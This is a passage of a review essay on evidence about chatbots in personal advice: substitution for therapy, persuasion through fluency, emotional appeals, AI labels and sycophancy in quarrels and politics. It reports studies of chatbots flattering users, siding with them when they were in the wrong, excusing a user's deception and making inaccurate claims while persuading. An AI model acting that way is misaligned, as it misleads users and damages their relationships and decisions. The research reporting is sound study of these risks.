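| Private therapist | 8% |
| Other mental health or wellbeing apps | 5% |
| National Health Service | 5% |

Few of them moved to professional care, which supports the defenders' claim that taking a chatbot away doesn't send most of its users to a therapist. Those who turned to general-purpose chatbots did so mainly because they were instantly available (78 per cent) and cheap (74 per cent), while only 18 per cent found them more helpful than the alternatives. The findings also suggest that restricting only specialised products may push people towards general-purpose ones.

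The survey has serious weaknesses. Most of its authors worked for Slingshot AI, only 5.3 per cent of the people invited responded, and those who did had used Ash much more than those who didn't. Nobody assessed how ill they were, so some may not have needed professional care. The results also show what people did after losing a chatbot, which may differ from what they would have done without ever having one. For example, someone who used to confide in her brother may have stopped while using Ash.

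Other users have a therapist and a chatbot at the same time. In the Belgian survey, 42 per cent of users from the general public were in therapy and another 40 per cent had been before. The researchers recruited volunteers, partly at lectures and through magazine articles, so these shares may not be typical. But the Essen clinic's patients were about as likely to use chatbots during therapy as before it. One Belgian respondent used AI for support between sessions, when the alternative is often to wait for the next appointment.

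Critics reply that using a chatbot as a stopgap can delay professional care. In the KFF poll, 42 per cent of those who had used AI for mental health advice later saw a mental health professional, so more than half did not. Some may not have needed to, and others may never have intended to.

West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* comes closer to Tappin's comparison. It asked whether information from AI had led people to avoid a provider they would otherwise have seen. Fourteen per cent said yes, which Gallup put at about 14 million people, according to FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions*. This is the best evidence that AI can keep people from care, although it covers all kinds of health care and doesn't show how many of the missed visits mattered.

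Chatbots can also direct people towards care. Seven per cent of all adults in the KFF poll had used AI to help decide whether to seek professional help for their mental health, and one patient in the study by Diel and colleagues said a chatbot had recommended seeing an experienced physician. The risk of delay also depends on how soon care is available. Stamatis and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.8 million people on waiting lists for mental health services in the UK. Using a chatbot while waiting does not delay treatment unless the person gives up her place in the queue, which she may do if she feels well enough after a few weeks.

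## Whether chatbots persuade by seeming clear or by stirring emotion

A chatbot can change a user's opinions as well as her mood. Someone who asks it about a quarrel with her sister may come away with a new opinion of her sister, and may act on it. Most experiments so far suggest that chatbots persuade mainly by giving answers that are easy to follow, and less by the emotional means people usually fear, such as warmth, guilt or alarm. However, nearly all of these experiments concern politics, quizzes or shopping rather than personal troubles.

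### How ease passes for understanding

In psychology, processing fluency is how easily a person takes in a message. According to *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, people find a message more credible when it is easy to process, and plain words, large type and strong contrast all make it easier.

The color of the print alone can make a statement seem truer. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements, some in black on a white background and others in yellow on white. Participants judged the faint yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the black ones more often than that, whether or not the statements were true. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* reviews 30 experiments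 of this kind. In one, people judged aphorisms more accurate when they rhymed. In another, people who read exercise instructions in an unclear font expected the exercise to take more time and skill, and were less willing to try it.

It is often reasonable to treat text that is easy to understand as more likely to be true, because a person who can explain something clearly has usually had to think about it first. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that language models weaken this connection, because they easily produce fluent text whether or not it is true. In its experiment, 81 readers gave fluent fabrications an average score of 6.28 and true passages 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few readers, the experiment could have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart, but the readers plainly had no strong ability to do so.

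The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen extended the idea from truth to understanding in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021). Nguyen argues that because people don't have time to investigate everything, they use a feeling of clarity to judge when they have looked into a matter enough. The feeling is a fair guide because real understanding tends to produce it. Someone who understands a subject can easily sort its parts, see how they connect, account for new cases and explain the subject to others.

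But a system of ideas can give people all these abilities and still be wrong. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories, which explain every event by a single plot, and the standard scores that bureaucracies use in place of more complicated values. Whoever designs such a system has an advantage over an honest explainer, who has to include the facts that don't fit. Perceived clarity is a reader's sense that a text is clear and that she understands its subject, whether or not she does. It is dangerous because people who feel it stop inquiring before they find the flaw.

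Suppose that Ruth, the imaginary user who quarrelled with her sister, tells a chatbot that her sister cancelled an hour before Ruth's birthday dinner and snapped at her when she complained. Ruth adds that her sister missed her graduation and housewarming. The chatbot answers in three short paragraphs that her sister resents the attention Ruth gets, so she avoids occasions that celebrate Ruth and becomes angry when Ruth notices. In fact, the sister had lost her job, could not afford the restaurant and was ashamed to say so. She had been ill on the day of the graduation and at work on the night of the housewarming.

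The chatbot's account is short and well ordered, so Ruth grasps it at once, and that ease makes it seem true. It also covers every fact she supplied, which impresses her more than it should, because she chose facts that resembled one another and left out the many times her sister did come. She then starts using the account to explain new events. When her sister sends a curt message in the morning, Ruth thinks she already knows what it means, and she can describe the whole pattern to a friend in a sentence. These abilities normally come with understanding, so she stops wondering and never asks her sister why she cancelled, though asking would have exposed the mistake.

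The reply did not have to be warm or alarming to mislead Ruth. Sycophancy would make this more likely, since a chatbot that favours its user will tend to give an explanation in which she is blameless. But a tidy account that blamed Ruth could mislead her in the same way.

The fluency experiments support only the first part of this account, that people are more likely to believe a statement when it is easy to process. Reading a legible font is also very different from hearing a satisfying explanation of why one's sister behaves as she does. To test whether people stop inquiring, researchers have to give them something to check.

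### Why AI text seems easier and truer

*Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read, liked better* is the closest test of whether chatbots have this advantage. Its four experiments compared persuasive messages by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with messages by ordinary people. In the first two, readers found the AI's messages easier to read, more truthful and more likeable, although the human messages were objectively easier to read. The third experiment matched the two sets for objective reading ease, and readers still preferred the AI's. Because more typical arguments might have explained this preference, the fourth experiment matched the arguments as well, and the result was the same.

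A text can feel easier to read even when it scores as harder, because standard measures of reading ease mostly count the length of words and sentences and miss whether each sentence leads naturally to the next. The paper suggests that readers constantly predict what comes next, much as a language model does when it writes. Text made of likely continuations would then take little effort to follow, even if the words are long. The experiments are consistent with this idea but do not rule out other explanations. They also compared GPT-4o with untrained writers, and a good journalist might have matched it.

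Other AI text also feels easier to read than readability measures suggest. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that explanations by language models were more complex and harder to read than those by people. The models' explanations also contained less evidence and expressed slightly less certainty. If such text feels clear, simple wording and a confident tone probably don't fully explain why.

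A reader can find a message truthful without changing her opinion. *Persuasive messages* measured perceived truth and liking, and inferred from those ratings that ease could contribute to persuasion. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about that inference. AI systems passed a text about artificial sweeteners along a chain of about a hundred steps. People found the final version more credible than the original and its level of confidence more appropriate, even when the original had been carefully hedged, but they were no more inclined to use sweeteners.

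### Whether it changes minds

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 4,829 Americans rated their support for policies such as a ban on assault weapons before and after reading a message. Messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 raised support by 2 to 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a neutral text. Readers nearly always assumed that a person had written the AI messages. They thought this person was better informed, more logical, less angry and less given to storytelling than the ordinary people who wrote other messages. Yet the human messages changed opinions just as much, so seeming more logical didn't give the AI any overall advantage, at least with the models of 2022.

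*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. For each question, a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, argued for one of the answers in a live chat. That answer was wrong about half the time. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for winning them over. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might be unhelpful.

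Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 per cent of the time, and the answer a human argued for 59.9 per cent of the time. The right baseline is 50 per cent, because a quiz taker who knew 70 per cent of the answers and ignored her partner would agree with 70 per cent of the correct suggestions and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, which averages 50 per cent. Claude therefore moved people 17.5 points from the baseline, and human persuaders moved them 9.9. Most of the difference came from wrong answers, which people accepted 45.7 per cent of the time from Claude and 35.4 per cent from a human. For correct answers, the figures were 88.6 and 85.1 per cent.

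Liu and colleagues also analysed the wording of the chats, and suggest that Claude did better because it expressed more conviction. Conviction is different from clarity, and the experiment varied neither. Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on and people discovered that their partner was unreliable. People who ask a chatbot about their private lives have no answer key, so they may take much longer to discover that it is unreliable, and Ruth might never find out.

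*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments in this field. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. The researchers instructed the model in each conversation to use one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values (moral reframing), and supplying facts and evidence. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Models told to supply information moved them by 10.6 points, more than with any other strategy. Moral reframing was less effective than the simple instruction to persuade, as was deep canvassing, a technique that political campaigners use in long doorstep conversations.

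Strategies that produced more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. That figure is uncertain because it comes from comparing only eight strategies. But Hackenburg and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the model or its training, and when they asked participants how much they had learned.

More information also meant more errors. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate. Under the other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78 per cent were accurate. Each conversation therefore contained at least nine inaccurate claims when it was told to supply information, and about two otherwise.

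The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. Across all the conversations, false claims had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly.

These results count against the idea that AI persuades mainly by stirring emotion, but they only partly support the idea that it persuades by seeming clear. Reasonable people are persuaded by evidence, and 81 per cent of the claims across all the experiments were accurate, so participants may have been responding to the evidence rather than to an impression of clarity. Twenty-five facts in quick succession are also hard to take in, which is evidence against the idea that replies persuade by being easy to follow. Good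 ordering might keep such a reply easy to follow while leaving the listener no time to check it. Participants' sense of having learned something is similar to perceived clarity, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure how clear the replies seemed.

Researchers also disagree about whether conversation persuades people more than a single message does. Hackenburg and colleagues found that reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o changed opinions by 6.1 points, and talking with the model changed them by about 3 points more. More than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which neither customised messages nor interactive debate worked better than one basic argument. The larger experiments could detect smaller differences, which may explain the disagreement.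 Even in those experiments, customising added less than half a point on average.

### Whether people stop checking

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of Nguyen's claim that a sense of clarity ends inquiry. In the study, 180 people made everyday decisions with a chatbot's help, such as renting a flat or buying earbuds, and each decision came with a short list of requirements. For half the participants, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one correct answer and two that each broke a requirement. In one case, a smart lock had to be working within a week, and the chatbot recommended an arrangement that would take two weeks. Participants could find every planted error by comparing the answer with the list beside it.

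Those who had answered questions felt that the chatbot understood them better and were more satisfied. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, and accepted more answers without changes:

| Type of answer | Accepted with no questions first | Accepted after two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61% | 76% |
| Containing an error | 39% | 52% |
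| All answers | 46% | 60% |

Some of this increase is sensible, because the questions let the chatbot match people's preferences, which gave people less reason to ask for changes. But acceptance rose almost as much for flawed answers as for correct ones, so the questions did not help people tell the two apart.

People who had answered the chatbot's questions were also more likely to accept an answer if its error concerned something the chatbot had asked about (60 per cent) than if the error was elsewhere (43 per cent). Zheng and colleagues suggest that being asked about a topic makes people feel that the chatbot has dealt with it. A simpler explanation is that those parts of the answer also matched what the person had just said they wanted, and a good match on one point may distract people from an error on another.

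The clearest evidence that people checked less after questions was the change in their reading time. They also opened the chatbot's sources and reported the planted errors less often, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants were not really renting a flat, and might have read more carefully if they had been.

If the effect carries over to personal advice, it complicates the common suggestion that chatbots should ask more clarifying questions. Therapists ask more of these questions than chatbots do, and critics see this as an advantage of therapists. If a chatbot asked Ruth two good questions about her sister, it might get useful information, but Ruth might also examine its answer less closely.

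Explanations can have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from a short profile whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of it.

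A neutral explanation made people follow the prediction more often but did not make their judgments more accurate. The extra agreement came mostly from cases where the prediction was wrong. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive, with exaggerated and manipulative language, had less effect on agreement than neutral ones. They also made people take longer to decide, and the pressure seems to have made some of them hesitate.

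### What emotion adds

The most direct evidence on emotion comes from an experiment on charitable giving. For *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people chat for three minutes with a chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity. Each of the chatbot's eight versions was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The pessimistic versions dwelt on loss and death and never mentioned hope. Afterwards, participants decided how much of an imaginary €10 to give.

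People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt markedly worse than those who talked to an optimistic one. They rated their mood 1.85 points lower, felt less in control, and thought the chatbot less trustworthy and less competent. Donations did not differ significantly across the eight versions. Pessimism raised them slightly, but the effect was only borderline significant. Emotional wording did no better than rational wording at raising donations.

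Genç and colleagues nonetheless warn that chatbots could use gloomy language to make people comply. Their results give this little support, and one is some evidence against it, since people in a better mood gave more. But participants rated their mood after deciding what to give, so giving may have improved their mood.

The experiment is not a strong test of emotional wording either. When Genç and colleagues asked a separate group to identify the chatbots' styles, fewer than half recognised the pessimistic rational versions as rational. Many participants assigned a rational appeal may therefore have found it emotional, which would hide a difference between the two styles. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. The money was also imaginary, and people may be freer with it than with their own.

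Other research also finds no advantage for emotion. Marusich and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that emotional messages persuade less than reasoned ones. One of them, by Bai and colleagues, fits this claim only loosely, because it compared AI messages with human ones, which persuaded equally well, rather than emotional and unemotional versions of the same message. The poor results of moral reframing in the British experiments are better evidence, because the researchers assigned the strategies at random.

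All these experiments involved strangers' causes and a single short conversation. A person who has confided in a companion chatbot for months may respond differently when it expresses disappointment than a volunteer in an experiment does to a gloomy appeal for donations. Emotion may also affect whom people consult in the first place. Someone who finds a chatbot comforting will probably return with more questions, which gives it more chances to persuade them. An experiment that assigns everyone to a chatbot cannot detect this effect, because participants don't choose whom to consult.

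Clarity and emotion also overlap. Nguyen describes clarity as a pleasant feeling. The people who answered clarifying questions felt better understood by the chatbot and more satisfied with its advice. Ruth may find the explanation convincing partly because she is relieved to finally make sense of her sister.

### Whether an AI label helps

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) suggests that mistaking AI text for a person's is not the only reason people believe it. In the study, 1,601 Americans each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told them that an expert AI model or a human policy expert had written it, or didn't say who wrote it.

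The messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it, so the result can't be explained by people ignoring it. The labels did not affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it. The AI label may have made the message about a point less persuasive than the human label did, but the data are consistent with anything from a loss of nearly 3 points to a small gain. Older people were a partial exception, and responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

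This finding suggests that knowing they are talking to a machine does little by itself to protect people who confide in chatbots. But Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views, whereas Ruth has had views on her sister for decades. They also think labels may have failed because AI messages rely on facts and logic, which people can find convincing whatever the source. A more personal message might become less persuasive once people knew that a machine had written it. If so, a label would weaken the effect of a chatbot's sympathy more than the effect of its explanations.

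## Whether agreeable advice changes what people decide

Someone may accept a chatbot's explanation of a quarrel and still do nothing about it. To learn whether advice changes decisions, researchers have to ask people later what they did, or give them a choice to make after the chat. Such studies suggest that people often act on what chatbots tell them. It is less clear whether an agreeable chatbot leads people to go further than they would have alone, and two large studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other on this.

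### How often people follow the advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 2,302 people chosen to represent the UK population (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Each participant picked health, careers or relationships as a topic. The researchers then randomly assigned most of them to discuss a problem in that area with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and the rest to talk to it about their hobbies.

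Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group, whose chatbot also gave plenty of suggestions. The 16-point difference shows that people follow advice on their problems more often than advice on their hobbies. It doesn't show how many decisions the advice changed, because there was no comparison group of people who had a problem but didn't discuss it with a chatbot. Someone whom GPT-4o told to ask for a pay rise may have been about to ask anyway. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

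Luettgau and colleagues found that telling the chatbot to be more careful, or to give more concrete steps, made no reliable difference to how many people followed its advice. But when GPT-4o could see a participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. This effect is small, but the chatbot had only a few facts about each participant. The researchers think the effect could be larger for a general-purpose chatbot that remembers months of conversation.

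People didn't seem more cautious when more depended on the advice. The researchers used software to grade how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. Participants followed high-stakes advice more than 60 per cent of the time, and the rate did not clearly fall as the stakes rose. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62 per cent followed the advice. But most participants had brought fairly minor problems, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions such as leaving a marriage or stopping a medicine.

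Following advice is a problem only if the advice is bad, and the advice in this study was mostly harmless. A filter checked every reply and replaced any it flagged as harmful. Without it, 22 participants (about 1 per cent) would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Ordinary users don't have this particular filter.

The advice did not make people feel better in the long run. Just after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up the difference had gone. People who followed the advice reported greater well-being than those who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed advice may have been more motivated to begin with.

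Luettgau and colleagues also found that people were no more likely to follow advice from conversations that scored higher for sycophancy overall. In a later, exploratory analysis, however, people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them more. They were also more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that they weren't just using the chatbot to approve plans they already had. But users help shape the conversation, so researchers can't tell from these correlations how flattery affects people's decisions. To find out, they have to assign people to more and less agreeable chatbots.

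### Agreement in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied whether agreeable advice changes what people decide in personal conflicts. They first measured how agreeable chatbots are by giving 11 language models thousands of requests for advice, including 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. In one example from Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a user had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend to be unemployed. The model replied that this behaviour seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

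The study's best-known result is that AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. According to Stanford University, this is an average over general requests for advice and the Reddit posts. The forum had sided with none of the Reddit writers, so the human rate there was zero and the figure must be a gap in percentage points. On the general requests, humans endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time and the models about 87 per cent. These rates exclude replies that took no side, and the typical model took a side in fewer than a third of its replies to the general requests.

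The choice of human judges also matters, because people on a forum devoted to judging strangers may be harsher than a friend would be. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised questions about the findings. Cheng and colleagues conceded in their response that "any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison point".

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how agreement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel where most people would think they were wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows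 how much higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic chatbot than with the critical one.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own quarrel, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received agreement. The effect was no stronger when the reply had a warmer tone or when participants believed a human had written it. The latter result fits the earlier finding that AI labels do little to weaken political messages. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

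The effects were smallest in the live chats, where people could weigh the chatbot's opinion against their own memories. Even these effects may be larger than those in bitter disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the study's preprint that they asked for ambiguous quarrels with fairly low stakes, partly so that people's beliefs could change. They also measured participants' intentions straight after the chat and did not check whether anyone went on to apologise.

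### Advice that narrows the gap

If agreement makes people surer of themselves, it might also exaggerate what they were already inclined to do, making a cautious investor more cautious, for example. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,510 Americans and 30 decisions that economists and other social scientists often study. The decisions included how much to invest, how much tax someone owed, and how much money to share with a stranger, and most of them affected participants' pay.

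Each participant faced ten of the decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding. The suggested opening message included the participant's leaning, and about 62 per cent of the considerations the chatbot raised supported it.

Conlon and Schwardmann define divergence as the gap between the average choices of people who lean in opposite directions. Suppose people can share up to $3 with a stranger. Without a chatbot, those who lean towards giving little give $1.00 on average, and those who lean towards giving a lot give $2.00, so the divergence is $1.00. The table uses invented figures to show three things a chatbot could do to the divergence. To compare different kinds of decision, the researchers divide each change in divergence by the standard deviation of the choices made without a chatbot,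 assumed here to be $1.00.

| Condition | Leaning towards little | Leaning towards a lot | Gap | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | $1.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 | – |
| Chatbot exaggerates leanings | $0.90 | $2.10 | $1.20 | +0.20 |
| Chatbot moderates leanings | $1.10 | $1.90 | $0.80 | −0.20 |
| Chatbot makes everyone more generous | $1.40 | $2.40 | $1.00 | 0 |

The actual result was close to the third row. Without a chatbot, the gap averaged 1.03 standard deviations. Talking to the ordinary chatbot lowered choices by 0.11 among people who leaned towards the higher option and raised them by 0.10 among people who leaned towards the lower one. This narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions. Only one decision, how much to pay for two bags of coffee, showed even weak evidence of a wider gap.

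Few experts had expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, and 82.3 per cent predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap. The researchers answered questions about sycophancy before making this prediction, which may have made them think of the danger. The survey also measured three yes-or-no decisions differently, and on that measure the gap narrowed by only 0.13. Even so, just 10 per cent of the experts predicted that it would narrow by at least that much.

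A narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement. People who lean opposite ways about sharing money may both be right about what they value, and a chatbot that drew them together could be making each act a little less like themselves. The gap is also a limited measure because a chatbot could change everyone's choices a great deal without affecting it, as the fourth row of the table shows. The better evidence that the advice helped comes from the seven decisions with a correct answer, in which people who had used the chatbot made smaller errors.

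Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to make people feel confident about the way they were leaning. The share of its considerations that supported that leaning rose to 77 per cent, and the narrowing almost disappeared, leaving the gap about the same as with no chatbot. Agreement therefore pushed people towards their original leanings, but other things in the conversation moved them away at least as much.

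### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with one that told people they were wrong. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, average willingness to repair the relationship was roughly 4.4 after agreement and 4.9 after criticism. Without a group that talked to no one, the experiment can't show whether agreement lowered willingness, criticism raised it, or both. Tappin similarly argues that the effect of a chatbot's emotional support depends on what it replaces.

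In similar comparisons, both studies found that people who talked to a more agreeable chatbot ended up closer to their original position than people who talked to a less agreeable one. The dispute is about how an ordinary chatbot compares with no advice, which neither study measured for quarrels.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compares a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, in which a second model removed any validating language from the replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation about a conflict with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. In a separate study, people discussed topics such as relationships, careers and personal habits with a chatbot over three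 weeks. Users of a sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of a challenging one, but not significantly more than users of a neutral one.

These results suggest that some of the effect found by Cheng and colleagues came from the criticism rather than the agreement. They don't prove it, because blame and perspective-taking differ from willingness to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also considered a neutral condition, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. If Ibrahim's participants did the same, both chatbots may have encouraged them.

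Agreement may also affect what people do without making them more certain. In the three-week study, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people who talked to either alternative. Its advice also focused more on the user, with less concern for others. Someone who was already fairly sure she should stop speaking to a friend might become more likely to do it, even if she felt no surer.

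The kinds of decision differ too. In a quarrel, nearly everyone who asks for advice starts out on their own side. Ruth's sister might also consult a chatbot, describe a birthday dinner she couldn't afford, and hear that Ruth was being inconsiderate. If each sister grew surer that she was right, their opinions would diverge, which is the effect Conlon and Schwardmann looked for. Cheng and colleagues couldn't measure this divergence because they heard from only one party to each quarrel.

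Conlon and Schwardmann think the gap in their study narrowed mainly because the chatbot gave people information, even while it flattered them. The gap narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts or raised more arguments against the person's leaning. It did not narrow more in longer conversations, which counts against the idea that people merely benefited from more time to think. These are correlations, but information is a plausible explanation. For example, someone may get her tax bill wrong because she has misread the tax bands, and a chatbot can correct her while praising her effort.

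Other research suggests that advice can be both flattering and useful. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, asked teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice to judge replies to Reddit users who were struggling with self-discipline. Without knowing who wrote each reply, they ranked those by GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the forum's most popular replies. The difference grew when they considered long-term benefit. They also preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5, although they thought GPT-4o slightly more eager to please. Because these raters were judging advice to other people, they may have been less susceptible to its flattery than the users who had asked for help.

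The chatbot has much less to offer in a private quarrel. It has information about tax bands, but its only information about Ruth's sister is what Ruth has typed. Her sister has the facts that would correct Ruth, and a reply that doesn't mention her sister's point of view won't prompt Ruth to ask for them. This could explain why agreement does more harm in quarrels, though no experiment has tested this explanation directly. The moral decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study showed at least as much narrowing as the others, but sharing $3 with a stranger doesn't threaten anyone's self-image. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that agreement may have stronger effects in conflicts and politics.

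They also suggest that people allow for flattery when they expect it. Suppose Ruth has learned that her chatbot rates every plan two points too high out of ten. When it gives her plan an eight, she takes that to mean six, so the flattery has no effect. If an update makes it add three points, it gives the same plan a nine, which Ruth takes to mean seven, one point too high. This would explain why ordinary sycophancy did little harm in the experiment while extra sycophancy weakened the benefit. It also fits the finding that the gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly, who had presumably learned what to expect.

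The evidence from quarrels fits this explanation less well. Stanford University reports that participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues rated the agreeable and critical chatbots as equally objective. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says that users know chatbots flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Ruth can subtract two points from a rating only if she realises that the chatbot has added them. She may notice this more easily in praise for an investment plan than in a sympathetic account of her own behaviour.

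### Political opinions

Politics falls somewhere between the two, because people have strong loyalties but facts are also available. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots, mostly about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. The researchers instructed some chatbots to validate the participant's views and others to question them. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the other conditions, which included a chatbot with no special instructions and one that talked about owning cats and dogs.

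The sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones did the opposite. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which is more evidence that people don't always take a chatbot's agreeableness into account. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, however, the study found no effect from the chatbots without special instructions. The results therefore show how a company could change its users' opinions by making a chatbot agree more, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of ordinary chatbots now.

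The third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy. Some chatbots gave facts that supported the user's side, while others validated the user without giving any facts. Opinions became more extreme mainly because of the facts, and people's enjoyment came mainly from the validation. This fits the earlier finding that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information. Even accurate facts can make an opinion more extreme when a chatbot selects only those that favour one side, although information seemed to moderate people in the economic decisions.

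Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied a similar problem without any politics. They had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule with help from a chatbot, in a version of a task the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. In the original, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and often guess that the rule is "even numbers going up by two". If they then test only sequences such as 8, 10, 12, every test succeeds, and they never find out that any rising numbers fit the rule. A chatbot's examples can likewise all be correct and still teach the person nothing. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study as evidence that AI may strengthen this habit of looking only for confirmation.

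A newer study found little effect on opinions. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 Americans discuss a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and stricter moderation of social media. They talked to an ordinary chatbot, one of two more sycophantic versions, or an "objective" version told to put accuracy before agreement. People changed their stated opinion in about 37 per cent of discussions, and this rate did not differ significantly between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective chatbot and 3.6 per cent with the ordinary one, but this difference became uncertain once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run.

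With only about 50 people for each version, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. People also feel less strongly about its topics than about abortion or gun control. Like the other experiments, it suggests that a chatbot that will disagree with users can make them less confident, but it doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot makes them more confident.

### Whether people prefer to hear agreement

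Cheng and colleagues argue that sycophancy will persist because people like it. In their experiments, people trusted the agreeable chatbot more than the critical one, thought its replies were better, and were about 13 per cent more willing to use it again. But many people would choose agreement over a scolding, so this comparison doesn't show how much agreement they want.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with each of three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. They didn't tell people which was which, and then asked which one they wanted to keep talking to. Most (54.6 per cent) chose the sycophantic chatbot. These people tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice had given the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised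 its objectivity.

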